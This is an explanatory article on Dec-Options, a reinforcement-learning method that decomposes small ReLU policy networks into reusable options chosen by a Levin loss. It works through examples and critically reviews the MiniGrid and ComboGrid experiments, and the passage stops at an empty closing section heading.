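# Levi Lelis on discovering options through neural network decomposition

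## Background: policies, options and the reuse of learned skills

Dec-Options is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error. It takes apart small neural networks that have learned one task and reuses the parts as multi-step skills on other tasks. Mahdi Alikhasi and Levi Lelis of the University of Alberta presented it in May 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as *Unveiling Options with Neural Network Decomposition*. Their 2024 preprint is titled *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition*. Lelis is a professor of computing science and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at Amii, an Alberta research institute. His group there works on algorithms that produce knowledge people can read, such as strategies for games. Alikhasi was his master's student and wrote a longer account of the method in his thesis, *Sub-Neural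 Policies* (2024).

The two wanted to know whether a network trained for one task already contains skills useful for other tasks, even though nobody trained it for that purpose. If it does, new agents can reuse skills from old ones.

### Learning from reward

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent takes an action in its current state, then receives a numerical reward and a new state. In a grid maze, the state might be the agent's cell and the layout around it, the actions might be to turn left, turn right or step forward, and the reward might be 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. A policy is a function that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to raise the expected value of the return, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the next reward and R₂ the one after it. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes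 later rewards count for less. This set-up is called a Markov decision process, provided that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Here the policy is a neural network that takes numbers describing the state as input and outputs action probabilities, and training adjusts the network's weights.

A task has sparse rewards when almost every step gives no reward, as in the maze. Such tasks are hard because a new network has random weights and chooses its actions more or less evenly, so it has nothing to learn from until it reaches the exit by chance. Suppose the exit is ten correct actions away. With three actions to choose from, the chance of producing those ten in order is one in 3¹⁰, so the agent needs 59,049 attempts on average. In an open room, many other routes also lead to the exit, so the agent needs far fewer attempts. The more often a wrong action undoes earlier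 progress, the closer the average comes to 59,049. Reaching the exit once is not enough to learn the route, because information about the reward has to spread backwards along the whole path. *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, published in The Gradient, explains that this makes the signal for the early actions weak and delayed.

An agent can start learning a new task from a policy that already solves a similar one, but this often fails. In *Same State, Different Task*, Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) identified one reason, which they call interference. Two tasks can require different, even opposite, actions in the same state. Their example is a grid with four rooms, where the goal is in the room below the agent in one task and in the room to the left in another. If the agent cannot see the goal, both tasks look the same from the starting cell, so no single policy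 takes the shortest path in both.

Interference is easy to confuse with catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites weights that an old task needed. Better training procedures can reduce forgetting, but not interference, where no setting of the weights would serve both tasks. Kessler and colleagues showed this with images that each contained two handwritten digits. The first task was to name the top-left digit, and the second was to name the bottom-right one. A network with one output layer lost almost all its ability at the first task after training on the second, even with established techniques for reducing forgetting. Giving each task its own output layer solved the problem.

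Alikhasi gives an example from his own test grids, where one task requires going up from the middle cells and another requires going down. The network in this example does receive the goal's position, so one network could in principle learn both tasks. But if it is trained only on the first task, the goal is always in the same place, and nothing in the training makes the network's output depend on that position. If the whole network is then reused on the second task, the agent will probably keep going up. Part of the network may still be useful, such as whatever moves the agent from one cell to the next, and Dec-Options exploits this possibility.

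### Options

To reuse part of an old policy, a new agent needs it in a form it can call. Alikhasi and Lelis use the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) defined in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* by three components: an initiation set, the states in which the option may start; a policy, which chooses actions while the option runs; and a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, an option for opening a door may start only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops once the door is open. A primitive action, one of the environment's own single-step actions, also fits this definition, as an option that always lasts one step. An agent can therefore use the same learning algorithm to choose among options and primitive actions.

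Dec-Options uses call-and-return execution, in which the agent picks an option and makes no further choice until that option terminates. Suppose the goal in an empty grid is six cells to the right of the agent and one cell down. With only the primitive actions up, down, left and right, the agent needs seven decisions to reach it. If the agent also has an option whose policy always moves right and which terminates after three steps, it can call the option twice and then move down. This takes three decisions, though still seven steps in the environment. Each decision now has five choices instead of four, but the chance of finding this route at random rises from one in 16,384 (4⁷) to better than one in 125 (5³). If the goal were only four cells to the right, a second call would overshoot it, and the agent would need its primitive actions to finish.

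Sutton and colleagues tested hand-made options in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each option took the agent from anywhere in a room to one of the room's exits. Agents with these options reached the goal much sooner than agents with only primitive actions, even in the first episode. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, agents with only the hallway options did worse in the long run than agents that also had the primitive actions.

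So options trade some precision for speed. In their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) compare them to subroutines in a program, and point out that a ready-made skill for opening doors may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. Committing to an option until it finishes can also lower performance. In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) calculated the loss exactly for a small grid in which every step takes away one point. An agent that always let each subtask finish, known as call-and-return, lost 12 points on average. Reconsidering at every step, with the same policies, reduced the loss to 11, and optimising the choice of subtasks for that way of acting reduced it to 8. They still use call-and-return to gather experience in one of their two training schemes, because commitment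 produces long coherent stretches of behaviour that step-by-step choice rarely does. Alikhasi and Lelis also look for the benefit of options in early exploration, so the loss that Liu and Jing describe bears more on the finished agent's performance than on how fast it starts to learn.

Sutton and colleagues wrote their options by hand. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering options automatically can take more data and computation than solving the task directly. They suggest making up for this by using the options on many tasks or by extracting them from existing knowledge. Dec-Options does some of both. It also determines the number and length of options from the data, whereas several earlier methods that Alikhasi reviews need a person to fix one or the other in advance.

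### A network as a set of switches

The method depends on the way a common kind of artificial neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), switches on and off. A ReLU neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron is active when it outputs the sum and inactive when it outputs zero.

A toy network has one input, x, and two ReLU neurons. The first computes x − 2, the second computes 5 − x, and the network outputs three times the first neuron's output minus the second's.

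| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Output of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 2 | inactive | active | x − 5 |
| 2 < x < 5 | active | active | 4x − 11 |
| x ≥ 5 | active | inactive | 3x − 6 |

The function as a whole bends at 2 and at 5, but within each row it is a straight line. The same holds for ReLU networks of any size. Once every switch is set, each neuron outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. (A policy network has one more stage, which squashes the final numbers into probabilities; the linearity holds for the numbers that enter that stage.)

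An activation pattern lists which neurons are active and which are inactive. Two neurons allow four patterns, though no input to the toy network turns both off. With more than one input variable, each pattern that occurs covers a region with flat sides, and the network is linear inside that region.

To find the pattern for a given input, one can check each neuron in order to see whether its sum is positive. This sequence of yes-or-no tests forms a decision tree. An ordinary decision tree tests one variable at a time, for instance whether x₁ exceeds 3. An oblique decision tree tests a weighted sum of several variables, for instance whether 2x₁ + x₂ exceeds 3, so it can divide the input space at a slant. Checking a ReLU neuron is an oblique test, even in the deeper layers, because once the earlier switches are known, a later neuron's sum is a linear function of the original input.

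Alikhasi and Lelis credit the mapping from networks to trees to two earlier papers. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, proved that oblique decision trees compute exactly the same functions as locally constant networks, a family of networks built from ReLU networks. They also showed that M neurons can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. Thirty neurons give over a billion leaves, so inspecting every part of the tree requires a small network. Their theorem does not quite cover policy networks, because a locally constant network returns one fixed value for each activation pattern, while a policy network's output still varies with the input inside the region where the pattern holds. Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, supplied an algorithm that turns an ordinary ReLU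 network into an oblique tree with the same output for every input. Dec-Options uses a close relative of that tree, the neural tree, which keeps the network's whole output layer at each leaf.

### The method in outline

Alikhasi and Lelis train the original networks on source tasks and try out the options on target tasks. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Train one policy network on each source task. Any algorithm that learns a neural policy will do, as long as the network uses ReLU or a similar two-part linear function.
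2. Decompose each network into sub-policies. A sub-policy is what remains of the policy when some of the neurons are held active, or held inactive, whatever the input.
3. Turn the sub-policies into options by letting each run for a set number of steps, and select a small group of them. The criterion, the Levin loss, favours options that would help an agent choosing at random to reproduce successful runs on the source tasks.
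4. Add the selected options to the primitive actions, and train a new agent on the target tasks with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

Under the 1999 definition, the initiation set of every such option is the set of all states, and the option terminates after its set number of steps. Sutton and colleagues had already allowed for options that time out in this way. Alikhasi and Lelis describe their method as learning from data both when an option should start and when it should stop. The data do determine how long each option lasts, but the description is generous about when it should start, because an option may start anywhere and the new agent still has to learn where calling one is useful. They state more plainly that the method assumes the target tasks resemble the source tasks closely enough for the options to carry over.

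## How options are extracted from a network and chosen

### Building the neural tree

Alikhasi and Lelis explain the decomposition on a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden layer of two ReLU neurons. The first neuron computes 2x₁ + x₂ + 1 and the second computes −2x₁ − x₂ + 1. The output layer subtracts the first neuron's output from the second's, adds 1, and applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns the result into the probability of action A. The only other action, B, has the remaining probability.

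At the root of the equivalent neural tree, the test is whether 2x₁ + x₂ + 1 is positive. If it is not, the first neuron is inactive and the path goes left; otherwise it goes right. On both sides the next node tests the second neuron. Each of the four leaves holds the output layer, simplified for one activation pattern:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Probability of A at the leaf | Inputs that reach the leaf |
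|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | σ(1) | none |
| inactive | active | σ(−2x₁ − x₂ + 2) | 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1 |
| active | inactive | σ(−2x₁ − x₂) | 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 |
| active | active | σ(−4x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) | 2x₁ + x₂ between −1 and 1 |

No input reaches the top leaf, because 2x₁ + x₂ would have to be both at most −1 and at least 1.

A sub-policy starts from a node below the root. For example, a sub-policy that starts at the root's left child always treats the first neuron as inactive and tests only the second. At the input (1, 1), the full network's first neuron is active and its second is inactive, so the probability of A is σ(−3), about 0.05, and the agent almost always takes B. In the sub-policy, both neurons count as inactive, so the path ends at the top leaf, where the probability of A is σ(1), about 0.73. The sub-policy therefore prefers A, based on a leaf that the original agent never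 used. Nothing in the training made that leaf sensible, so the method needs a later step to find out which sub-policies are good.

Starting at the right child fixes the first neuron as active, so the neuron outputs its weighted sum even when that sum is negative and a ReLU would normally output zero.

### How many sub-policies there are

The tree for two neurons has seven nodes, and each node is the start of one sub-policy. A tree for d neurons in one hidden layer has 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 nodes. Which sub-policies a tree yields depends on the order in which it tests the neurons. A tree with the second neuron at its root yields two sub-policies that the first tree lacks, which fix the second neuron and leave the first one free. Two neurons therefore yield nine sub-policies in total.

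Alikhasi and Lelis give the general total as the sum, for i from 0 to d, of C(d, i) · 2ⁱ, where i is the number of fixed neurons, C(d, i) is the number of ways to choose them, and 2ⁱ is the number of ways to set them. The sum equals 3ᵈ by the binomial theorem. A direct count gives the same result, since each of the d neurons is fixed active, fixed inactive or left free.

Options always take the more probable action, so in the two-neuron example each sub-policy amounts to a rule for when to take A. Alikhasi and Lelis do not list the rules, but they follow from the weights. With u standing for 2x₁ + x₂, they are:

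| | Second neuron free | Second fixed inactive | Second fixed active |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First neuron free** | A if u < 0.5 | A if u < 0 | A if u < 0.5 |
| **First fixed inactive** | always A | always A | A if u < 2 |
| **First fixed active** | A if u < 0.5 | A if u < 0 | A if u < 0.5 |

The nine sub-policies give only four different rules, and four of the nine give the original rule. The rule that differs most from the original is "always A". If A meant "step forward", this rule would be a skill for walking straight ahead, extracted from a network that steps forward only in some states.

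Each source network in the experiments has six hidden neurons and therefore 729 sub-policies. Alikhasi and Lelis kept the networks this small so that they could examine every sub-policy, and a failure would mean that no helpful option existed, not that they had missed one. The method as tested does not scale to larger networks. In one of their two test environments, the networks trained on the target tasks have 16 hidden neurons, which would give 43 million sub-policies, and 50 neurons in one layer would give about 7 × 10²³.

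This limits one of the advantages they name, that options can be extracted from "legacy agents" trained for another purpose. Such an agent may well contain useful sub-policies, but nobody can check them all unless its network is tiny. Alikhasi leaves larger networks to future work and suggests a combinatorial search of only some of the sub-policies.

### From sub-policies to options

A sub-policy chooses one action at a time. To turn it into an option, Alikhasi and Lelis run it in a loop of z steps. At each step, the agent feeds its current state to the sub-policy and takes the most probable action. They make a separate option for every z from 1 to the length of the longest trajectory, where a trajectory is the record of states and actions from one run of a trained policy on its source task. If the longest trajectory had 40 steps, four source networks of six neurons, with 729 sub-policies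 each, would produce 4 × 729 × 40 = 116,640 candidate options.

Because the sub-policy responds to the state at every step, the same option can turn in one place and go straight in another. Alikhasi tests whether this flexibility matters by comparing these options with fixed sequences of actions, such as "left, left, forward", selected in the same way.

### The Levin loss

Adding 116,640 options to three or four primitive actions would make the useful ones hard to find, so the method needs a measure of how much a small set of options helps. The measure comes from *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018), a paper on search that Lelis wrote with Orseau, Lattimore and a fourth author. They wanted to solve puzzles by using a policy to guide which moves to try first. One such puzzle was Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets.

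A search that always tries the most probable sequences first can fail to find a solution. Suppose that one opening move has probability ½ and leads into an endless corridor with no further choices. Every sequence along the corridor keeps probability ½, so the search never reaches a solution elsewhere with probability ¼. Orseau and colleagues therefore ranked sequences by length divided by probability, an idea they adapted from a search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. They proved that the number of nodes (positions in the tree of possible sequences) the resulting algorithm, Levin tree search, examines before reaching a solution is at most the solution's length divided by its probability. They also proved that if an agent knows the solution's length and keeps sampling sequences of that length from its policy, the same ratio bounds the expected number of steps until it succeeds.

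The second result is the basis of the Levin loss as Alikhasi and Lelis use it. For a trajectory T and a policy π, the loss is

L(T, π) = |T| / ∏ π(s, a),

where |T| is the length of the trajectory and the product runs over its state–action pairs. One over the product is the expected number of attempts until the agent samples the whole trajectory, and |T| is the cost of each attempt.

Orseau and colleagues had suggested at the end of their paper that one could learn a policy by minimising such bounds, and *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) describes optimising a policy's parameters in this way. Dec-Options instead keeps the policy fixed and changes the set of available actions. The policy is uniform, so it gives every primitive action and every option the same probability. Alikhasi and Lelis chose it because it resembles that of a network that has barely begun to train. As training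 continues, the agent moves away from uniform choice and the loss describes its behaviour less accurately.

The loss also depends on the assumptions that the same action in the same state always has the same result and that every run starts in the same state. On a slippery floor, for example, an agent could choose all the right actions and still end up somewhere else, and the formula has no term for that.

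In the worst case, the Levin loss is a nearly exact measure of difficulty. Orseau and Lelis (2021), in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, proved that for any search algorithm, there are problems on which it needs nearly as many steps as the bound allows. But where many routes lead to the goal, the loss for a single route can greatly overestimate the difficulty. In an open grid with four movement actions and a goal two cells right and two cells down, one particular shortest route has probability 1/256 under the uniform policy, which gives a loss of 4 × 256 = 1,024. There are six such routes, so an agent that can take any of them needs only about 171 steps on average. Because the Levin loss measures how hard it is to repeat what the old agent did, it suits narrow corridors better than open rooms.

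### What an added option costs

Under the uniform policy, if the agent has n choices at each decision and needs M decisions to reproduce a trajectory of length |T|, the loss is |T| · nᴹ. Adding an option raises n by one but may also lower M.

An option helps only if the fall in M outweighs the rise in n, which often does not happen. An option with z = 1 never helps, because it does not reduce the number of decisions. An option that duplicates another does not help either, which excludes the repeated rules in the two-neuron example. With three primitive actions and a trajectory of 20 steps, the first option has to reduce the number of decisions to 15 or fewer, because 4¹⁵ is less than 3²⁰ but 4¹⁶ is more.

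To compute M, the algorithm must determine where an option can replace recorded actions. Alikhasi defines an option as applicable at a state if its next z actions match the next z actions in the trajectory. This comparison needs only the recorded states, so scoring an option takes no new steps in the environment. The actions must match exactly, so an option that turned right three times where the old agent turned left once would get no credit, even if it reached the same cell.

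When two options overlap, using one rules out the other. An option that starts at the first state may still be running at the second, where a longer and better option could have started. The algorithm handles this with dynamic programming, solving short stretches first and building longer ones from them. It keeps a table with one entry per state, holding the fewest decisions needed to reach that state. The entries start as 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, as if the agent had only primitive actions. The algorithm then goes through the states in order, checking first whether a primitive action from the previous state lowers the current state's entry, and then whether any option that starts at the current state lowers the entry for the state where that option ends.

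Alikhasi and Lelis illustrate this with a trajectory of six states, s₀ to s₅, and two options. The first, ω₁, leads from s₀ to s₂, and the second, ω₂, leads from s₁ to s₄. Alikhasi prints the table after each pass; two of the passes change nothing, and the others run as follows:

| After processing | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | primitive actions only |
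| s₀ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | ω₁ reaches s₂ in one decision |
| s₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | ω₂ reaches s₄ in two |
| s₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | ω₁ and one primitive action reach s₃ |
| s₅ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | one more primitive action after ω₂ |

Reaching the end takes at least three decisions: a primitive action to s₁, ω₂ to s₄, and a primitive action to s₅. Each decision has probability ¼, so the loss is 6/(¼)³ = 384. The 6 is the number of states, although the formula in the main text counts state–action pairs and the trajectory has only five actions. For a single trajectory, this doesn't affect which options are selected, because the factor is the same for every set of options.

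Three is the fewest decisions that can produce the trajectory, but the agent could also produce it with ω₁ and three primitive actions, or with five primitive actions. Adding the probabilities of all three ways would give a loss of about 293, so the algorithm's figure is an upper bound on the expected loss, even in an environment that meets its assumptions.

While filling the table, the algorithm finds every recorded state where an option fits. It uses these states only to compute the loss and then discards them, so the new agent has no information about where the option worked before. Because options run for a fixed length z, an option that crosses a room in six steps will also run for six steps in a room four cells wide, and the last steps are wasted unless its sub-policy happens to turn at the wall. A termination condition that depended on the state could stop the option at the wall.

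### Choosing the set

A probability of ¼ with two options implies two primitive actions. Alikhasi and Lelis stop at the loss for both options together, but the same formula gives the loss for every possible set:

| Options available | Choices per decision | Decisions needed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 5 | 6 × 2⁵ = 192 |
| ω₁ only | 3 | 4 | 6 × 3⁴ = 486 |
| ω₂ only | 3 | 3 | 6 × 3³ = 162 |
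| ω₁ and ω₂ | 4 | 3 | 6 × 4³ = 384 |

So the pair in the worked example is twice as bad as having no options. ω₁ saves one decision, which is too little to make up for the extra choice, and ω₂ alone is best.

With thousands of candidates, comparing every subset is infeasible, and choosing the best one is NP-hard, which means no known efficient method always finds it. Alikhasi and Lelis use a greedy procedure. It starts with no options and repeatedly adds the one that lowers the total loss the most. It stops when no addition would lower the loss further, and this determines the number of options. In the example, it adds ω₂ and then stops because adding ω₁ would raise the loss from 162 to 384.

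Greedy selection can miss options that are valuable only together. Suppose the agent has two primitive actions and a trajectory of six steps, with one option that covers the first three steps and another that covers the last three. Without options, the agent needs 2⁶ = 64 attempts on average. Either option alone leaves four decisions with three choices each, or 3⁴ = 81 attempts. Both together leave two decisions with four choices each, or 4² = 16 attempts. Because neither option alone reduces the number of attempts, the greedy procedure returns no options.

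The total loss is an unweighted sum over trajectories, and each trajectory's loss grows exponentially with its number of decisions, so the longest trajectories dominate. With three primitive actions and no options, a 20-step trajectory contributes over 100,000 times as much as a 10-step one. Adding an option that doesn't help with the longer trajectory multiplies that trajectory's loss by (4/3)²⁰, or about 315, so the procedure will reject the option however much it helps with the shorter one. The first options chosen must therefore help with the hardest source task. This priority is reasonable if the target tasks are harder still, though Alikhasi and Lelis do not discuss it.

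This selection could still favour options that only replay an old solution. In the six-state example, an option that ran the original policy for all five steps would reproduce the trajectory in a single decision. Its loss would be 6 × 3 = 18, far below the 162 of ω₂, but it might be useless on any other task. To guard against this, Alikhasi and Lelis score the options from each network only on the trajectories of the other source tasks. An option that fits only its own maze will rarely match the actions recorded in a different one. However, the source mazes are usually of the same size and kind, so a low loss is evidence that an option carries over among them and only indirect evidence that it will help on the target tasks.

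## What the experiments found

Alikhasi and Lelis tested Dec-Options in two grid environments that are hard to explore for different reasons. The agent sees only a few cells at a time in MiniGrid, while in ComboGrid it sees the whole grid but needs four actions to move one cell.

### MiniGrid and ComboGrid

MiniGrid is a public library of small grid tasks. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward. Its observation includes the direction it faces and the 5×5 patch of cells in front of it, except cells hidden by walls. The library's default view is 7×7, but Alikhasi shrank it so that a very small network could take it as input.

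The three source tasks are 9×9 grids with one wall to get past, and the three target tasks are 19×19 grids with four connected rooms. The agent and the goal are in the same room in Four Rooms 1, in neighbouring rooms in Four Rooms 2, and in rooms that are not neighbours in Four Rooms 3. On the source tasks, the agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the goal. On the target tasks, it gets a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and each episode lasts at most 361 steps.

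Alikhasi and Lelis built ComboGrid for this work. None of its three primitive actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2, moves the agent on its own. The agent moves down by taking 0, 2, 2, 1 in that order, up with 0, 0, 1, 1, right with 1, 2, 1, 0, and left with 1, 0, 2, 2. A wrong sequence leaves the agent in its cell and resets its progress towards a move. Only four of the 81 possible four-action sequences work, so an agent that picks actions at random moves about once in 20 tries.

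The grids run from 3×3 to 6×6. Each size has four source tasks, which differ in where the agent and the goal are placed, and one target task. In the target task, the agent starts in the middle and collects four markers, one on each side of the grid, for 10 points each. On the 6×6 grid, the agent has 576 steps, enough for 144 moves.

A ComboGrid network has separate inputs for every cell, so a network trained on a 5×5 grid cannot run on a 6×6 one. The ComboGrid experiments therefore do not test whether skills carry over to a larger grid. The MiniGrid experiments do, because the agent's view is 5×5 whatever the size of the grid.

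### The comparison methods

All the source networks for Dec-Options learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly and limits how far each update can change it. On the target tasks Alikhasi and Lelis used PPO again and, separately, a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the return each action will bring and picks the highest. They compared Dec-Options with nine other methods:

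| Question | Method | What the new agent has | Target algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is reuse better than starting from nothing? | Vanilla-RL | primitive actions only | PPO and DQN |
| | ez-greedy | primitive actions, and now and then a random one repeated for several steps | PPO |
| Would the old policies do, without taking them apart? | Neural-Augmented | each source policy as one extra action | PPO |
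| | Dec-Options-Whole | options made from complete source policies | PPO |
| Would the old weights do? | Transfer-PPO | a network that starts from the previous task's weights | PPO |
| | Progressive Neural Networks | the earlier networks' features, plus new neurons | PPO |
| Are parts of a network better used as options or as policies? | Modulating-Mask | a blend of masks from earlier tasks, each of which picks out part of a shared network | PPO |
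| Could the agent learn options on the target task itself? | Option-Critic | options that it learns together with the policy for choosing among them | DQN |
| | DCEO | options that it learns in order to explore more of the grid | DQN |

Dec-Options-Whole is the most important comparison for the claim about decomposition. It uses the same kind of source networks, the same loops of z steps and the same selection by Levin loss as Dec-Options, but it does not decompose the networks. In MiniGrid it therefore selects from only three policies, one for each source task, while Dec-Options selects from 2,187. Those 2,187 include the three complete policies, because a sub-policy with no neuron fixed is the original policy. Any advantage for Dec-Options must therefore come from the other 2,184.

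It is less certain what the trained networks contributed. With so many candidates, some options will match the recorded actions by luck, even if training put nothing useful into them. One could check this by decomposing networks with random, untrained weights and selecting options from them in the same way. If those options helped as much, the skills would come from the selection and not from the trained network. Alikhasi and Lelis report no such test. They do score each network's options only on tasks other than the one it was trained on, which makes a lucky match less likely, but an option can still match several recorded routes by luck when the routes are short and similar.

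The comparison with Modulating-Mask is harder to interpret because the two methods differ in network size as well as in how they use the parts. Modulating-Mask's network has three shared layers of 200 neurons each, followed by another 200 neurons for the policy, while Dec-Options takes its parts from networks with six neurons.

### Learning on the target tasks

With PPO, Vanilla-RL failed to learn a good policy even in Four Rooms 1. The agent must face the correct direction before a step forward helps, and it sees too little to know which direction that is. Alikhasi had expected ez-greedy to do well there because walking in a straight line covers a lot of ground, but it did little better than Vanilla-RL. It starts repeating actions at random, with a probability setting of only 0.01, and repeating a turn only spins the agent in place. Transfer-PPO and Progressive Neural Networks also struggled,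 which Alikhasi and Lelis attributed to interference between tasks.

Dec-Options, Dec-Options-Whole, Neural-Augmented and Modulating-Mask all did well in Four Rooms 1, so the old policies are useful without decomposition when the goal is in the same room. In Four Rooms 2, most methods struggled, and most of those that still succeeded reused something from the source tasks. In Four Rooms 3, only Dec-Options learned optimal policies.

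"Optimal" is a fairly loose standard here. The plotted return is not discounted, so an agent scores the full 1 if it reaches the goal within its 361 steps, even by an indirect route.

The trend was similar in ComboGrid. On the 3×3 grid, most methods performed about equally. On the 4×4 grid, Dec-Options and Dec-Options-Whole both reached an optimal policy sooner than the others, and on the 6×6 grid Dec-Options was fastest. Decomposition thus helped more on larger grids, which is roughly what one would expect if it mainly improves exploration, since even a random agent soon finds the markers on a 3×3 grid.

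In the DQN experiments, Option-Critic, DCEO and Dec-Options all beat Vanilla-RL in MiniGrid, and Dec-Options' lead in ComboGrid grew with the size of the grid. Alikhasi and Lelis note that Option-Critic and DCEO begin the target task with no experience of related tasks, so they are solving a different and harder problem. Dec-Options-Whole has no DQN version, so the evidence for decomposition itself comes entirely from the PPO experiments.

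### What the options do

Alikhasi writes out one episode from a trained agent in Four Rooms 3. The agent takes 39 steps but makes ten decisions, choosing seven primitive actions and calling the same option three times. The option lasts 14 steps on each of the first two calls and four on the last, when the agent reaches the goal.

The three calls produce different actions. On the first, the agent goes forward 11 times, turns, and goes forward twice more. On the second, it turns, goes forward 12 times, and turns again. On the third, it turns and goes forward three times to the goal. Every turn is in the same direction, so the skill seems to be roughly to keep going forward and turn that way depending on what the agent sees. No one designed this skill, and the source grids were less than half as wide as the grid where the agent uses it.

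The route also includes two unnecessary turns, though the agent still gets its full point. Just before the second call, the agent turns the other way with a primitive action, and the option's first action turns it straight back. Without those two turns, the route would take 37 steps.

An agent that chooses evenly among three primitive actions has a one in 3³⁹ chance of producing these 39 steps, or about one in four billion billion. With this option added, the agent can produce them with ten decisions among four choices, which has a chance of about one in a million. Both figures overstate the task's difficulty, because many other routes lead to the goal. The episode also comes from an agent that had finished training, so it shows how the agent uses the option but not how it first found the goal.

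The ComboGrid options are less tidy than the four a person would presumably write, one for each direction. On the 3×3 grid, the learned options come close to complete moves, but one covers only part of a move to the left. On the 4×4 grid, a single four-step option moves the agent down, right or left depending on where it is. Another, two-step option supplies the first half of an upward move on one call and the second half on the next. On the 5×5 grid, one option stops one action short of two upward moves. The agent then calls a two-step option that supplies the missing action and begins a move to the right. Such options are a natural result of the selection procedure, which counts decisions along a recorded route and does not reward an option for ending at the edge of a cell.

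Alikhasi and Lelis also mapped which cells the agents visited while learning Four Rooms 1. The Dec-Options agent spent most of its early steps in the room with the goal, while the Vanilla-RL agent spent some of its steps in the other rooms. Alikhasi describes the Dec-Options agent's exploration as more deliberate. But in Four Rooms 1 the agent starts in the same room as the goal, so an agent that tended to stay put would also look deliberate. A map of Four Rooms 3 would have been better evidence.

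### Would fixed sequences of actions do as well?

The paper and the thesis each include a test of whether any set of long actions could help in these environments, even if the actions don't come from a neural network.

Alikhasi and Lelis compared Dec-Options with a baseline that gave ComboGrid agents four options, each a random sequence of six actions. Dec-Options did better, but this baseline is weak, since the chance that at least one of the four sequences begins with a working move is only about 18%. They explain that they chose six because Dec-Options selects six options on average, but that is no reason to make each option six actions long.

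Alikhasi's test, called Open-Loop, is much stricter. He generated every possible sequence of actions up to a maximum length and used the same Levin-loss procedure to choose among them. These options play out the same way regardless of what the agent sees. The full set of sequences contains an exact match for any stretch of a recorded route up to the maximum length.

Open-Loop did well in Four Rooms 1, but only Dec-Options learned an optimal policy in Four Rooms 3. Alikhasi concludes that options are more useful on new tasks when they respond to what the agent observes.

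The Four Rooms 3 episode shows why this is plausible. One reactive option produced two action sequences there, with the four actions of the third call matching the first four of the second. An agent with fixed sequences would need a separate option for each, giving it five choices per decision instead of four. Over ten decisions, that makes sampling the whole route about nine times less likely.

Alikhasi reports that Dec-Options learned faster than the other methods on the 6×6 ComboGrid, although ComboGrid should suit Open-Loop better because a move always takes the same four actions and four fixed options would cover all of them. The options from the 4×4 grid suggest the same explanation, since one of them could replace three fixed moves. However, such an option always goes the same way in a given cell with the same markers left and the same recent actions, so the agent has to use something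 else to go a different way.

Open-Loop is the best test for answering the sceptic because it shows that long actions chosen by Levin loss are not enough in the hardest room task. Only a test with untrained networks, which was not run, could show whether the reactive behaviour has to come from a trained network.

### How far to trust the results

Alikhasi and Lelis ran each method 30 times, discarded the six worst runs, and plotted the average of the other 24 with a 95% confidence interval. They did this for every method, so it does not obviously favour their own, but it hides failures. A method that reached the goal in 24 runs and never in the other six would appear as 1, with no visible uncertainty, though its average over all 30 runs would be 0.8. A method that succeeded in 15 runs would appear at about 0.63 instead of 0.5.

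In Four Rooms 3, the other methods fell short even with their worst runs removed, so their failure is well supported. The success of Dec-Options is less certain, because up to one in five of its runs could have failed without showing in the plot.

The results appear mainly as learning curves, with no table of final returns or of the steps each method needed to reach a given return. Readers can see which method was ahead but cannot easily tell by how much.

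They also tuned each method separately for each target task. For the PPO methods in MiniGrid, they searched over 125 combinations of five learning rates, five limits on the size of updates, and five values of a parameter that encourages random actions. This gives the competing methods a fair chance, but the learning curves leave out the extra training on the target task that each combination requires. Someone who had to tune this thoroughly for every new task would probably use more training steps on tuning than the options saved. Dec-Options ended up with identical PPO settings in Four Rooms 2 and 3, which is weak evidence that it may need less tuning.

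The curves show learning on the target task only after the source networks have been trained, and neither the paper nor the thesis reports how many steps that earlier training took. This omission hardly affects the comparison with Dec-Options-Whole, which needs the same source networks, but it matters a good deal for the comparison with Vanilla-RL, Option-Critic and DCEO, which need none. Three source networks served three target tasks in MiniGrid, while four served only one in ComboGrid. If the aim had been only to solve that one ComboGrid task, training four other agents first might well have been slower than learning the task directly.

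The target tasks also resemble the source tasks, as the method assumes. They share the same actions and form of observation, and in ComboGrid the same four action sequences move the agent in every task. Alikhasi and Lelis did not test the options on a task where the old skills are useless. The options should do harm on such a task, at least at first. With three primitive actions and six options, a new agent picks any particular primitive action one time in nine instead of one in three. It would therefore be 243 times less likely to find a useful sequence of five primitive actions by chance if no option covered any of it.

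### The scale of the experiments

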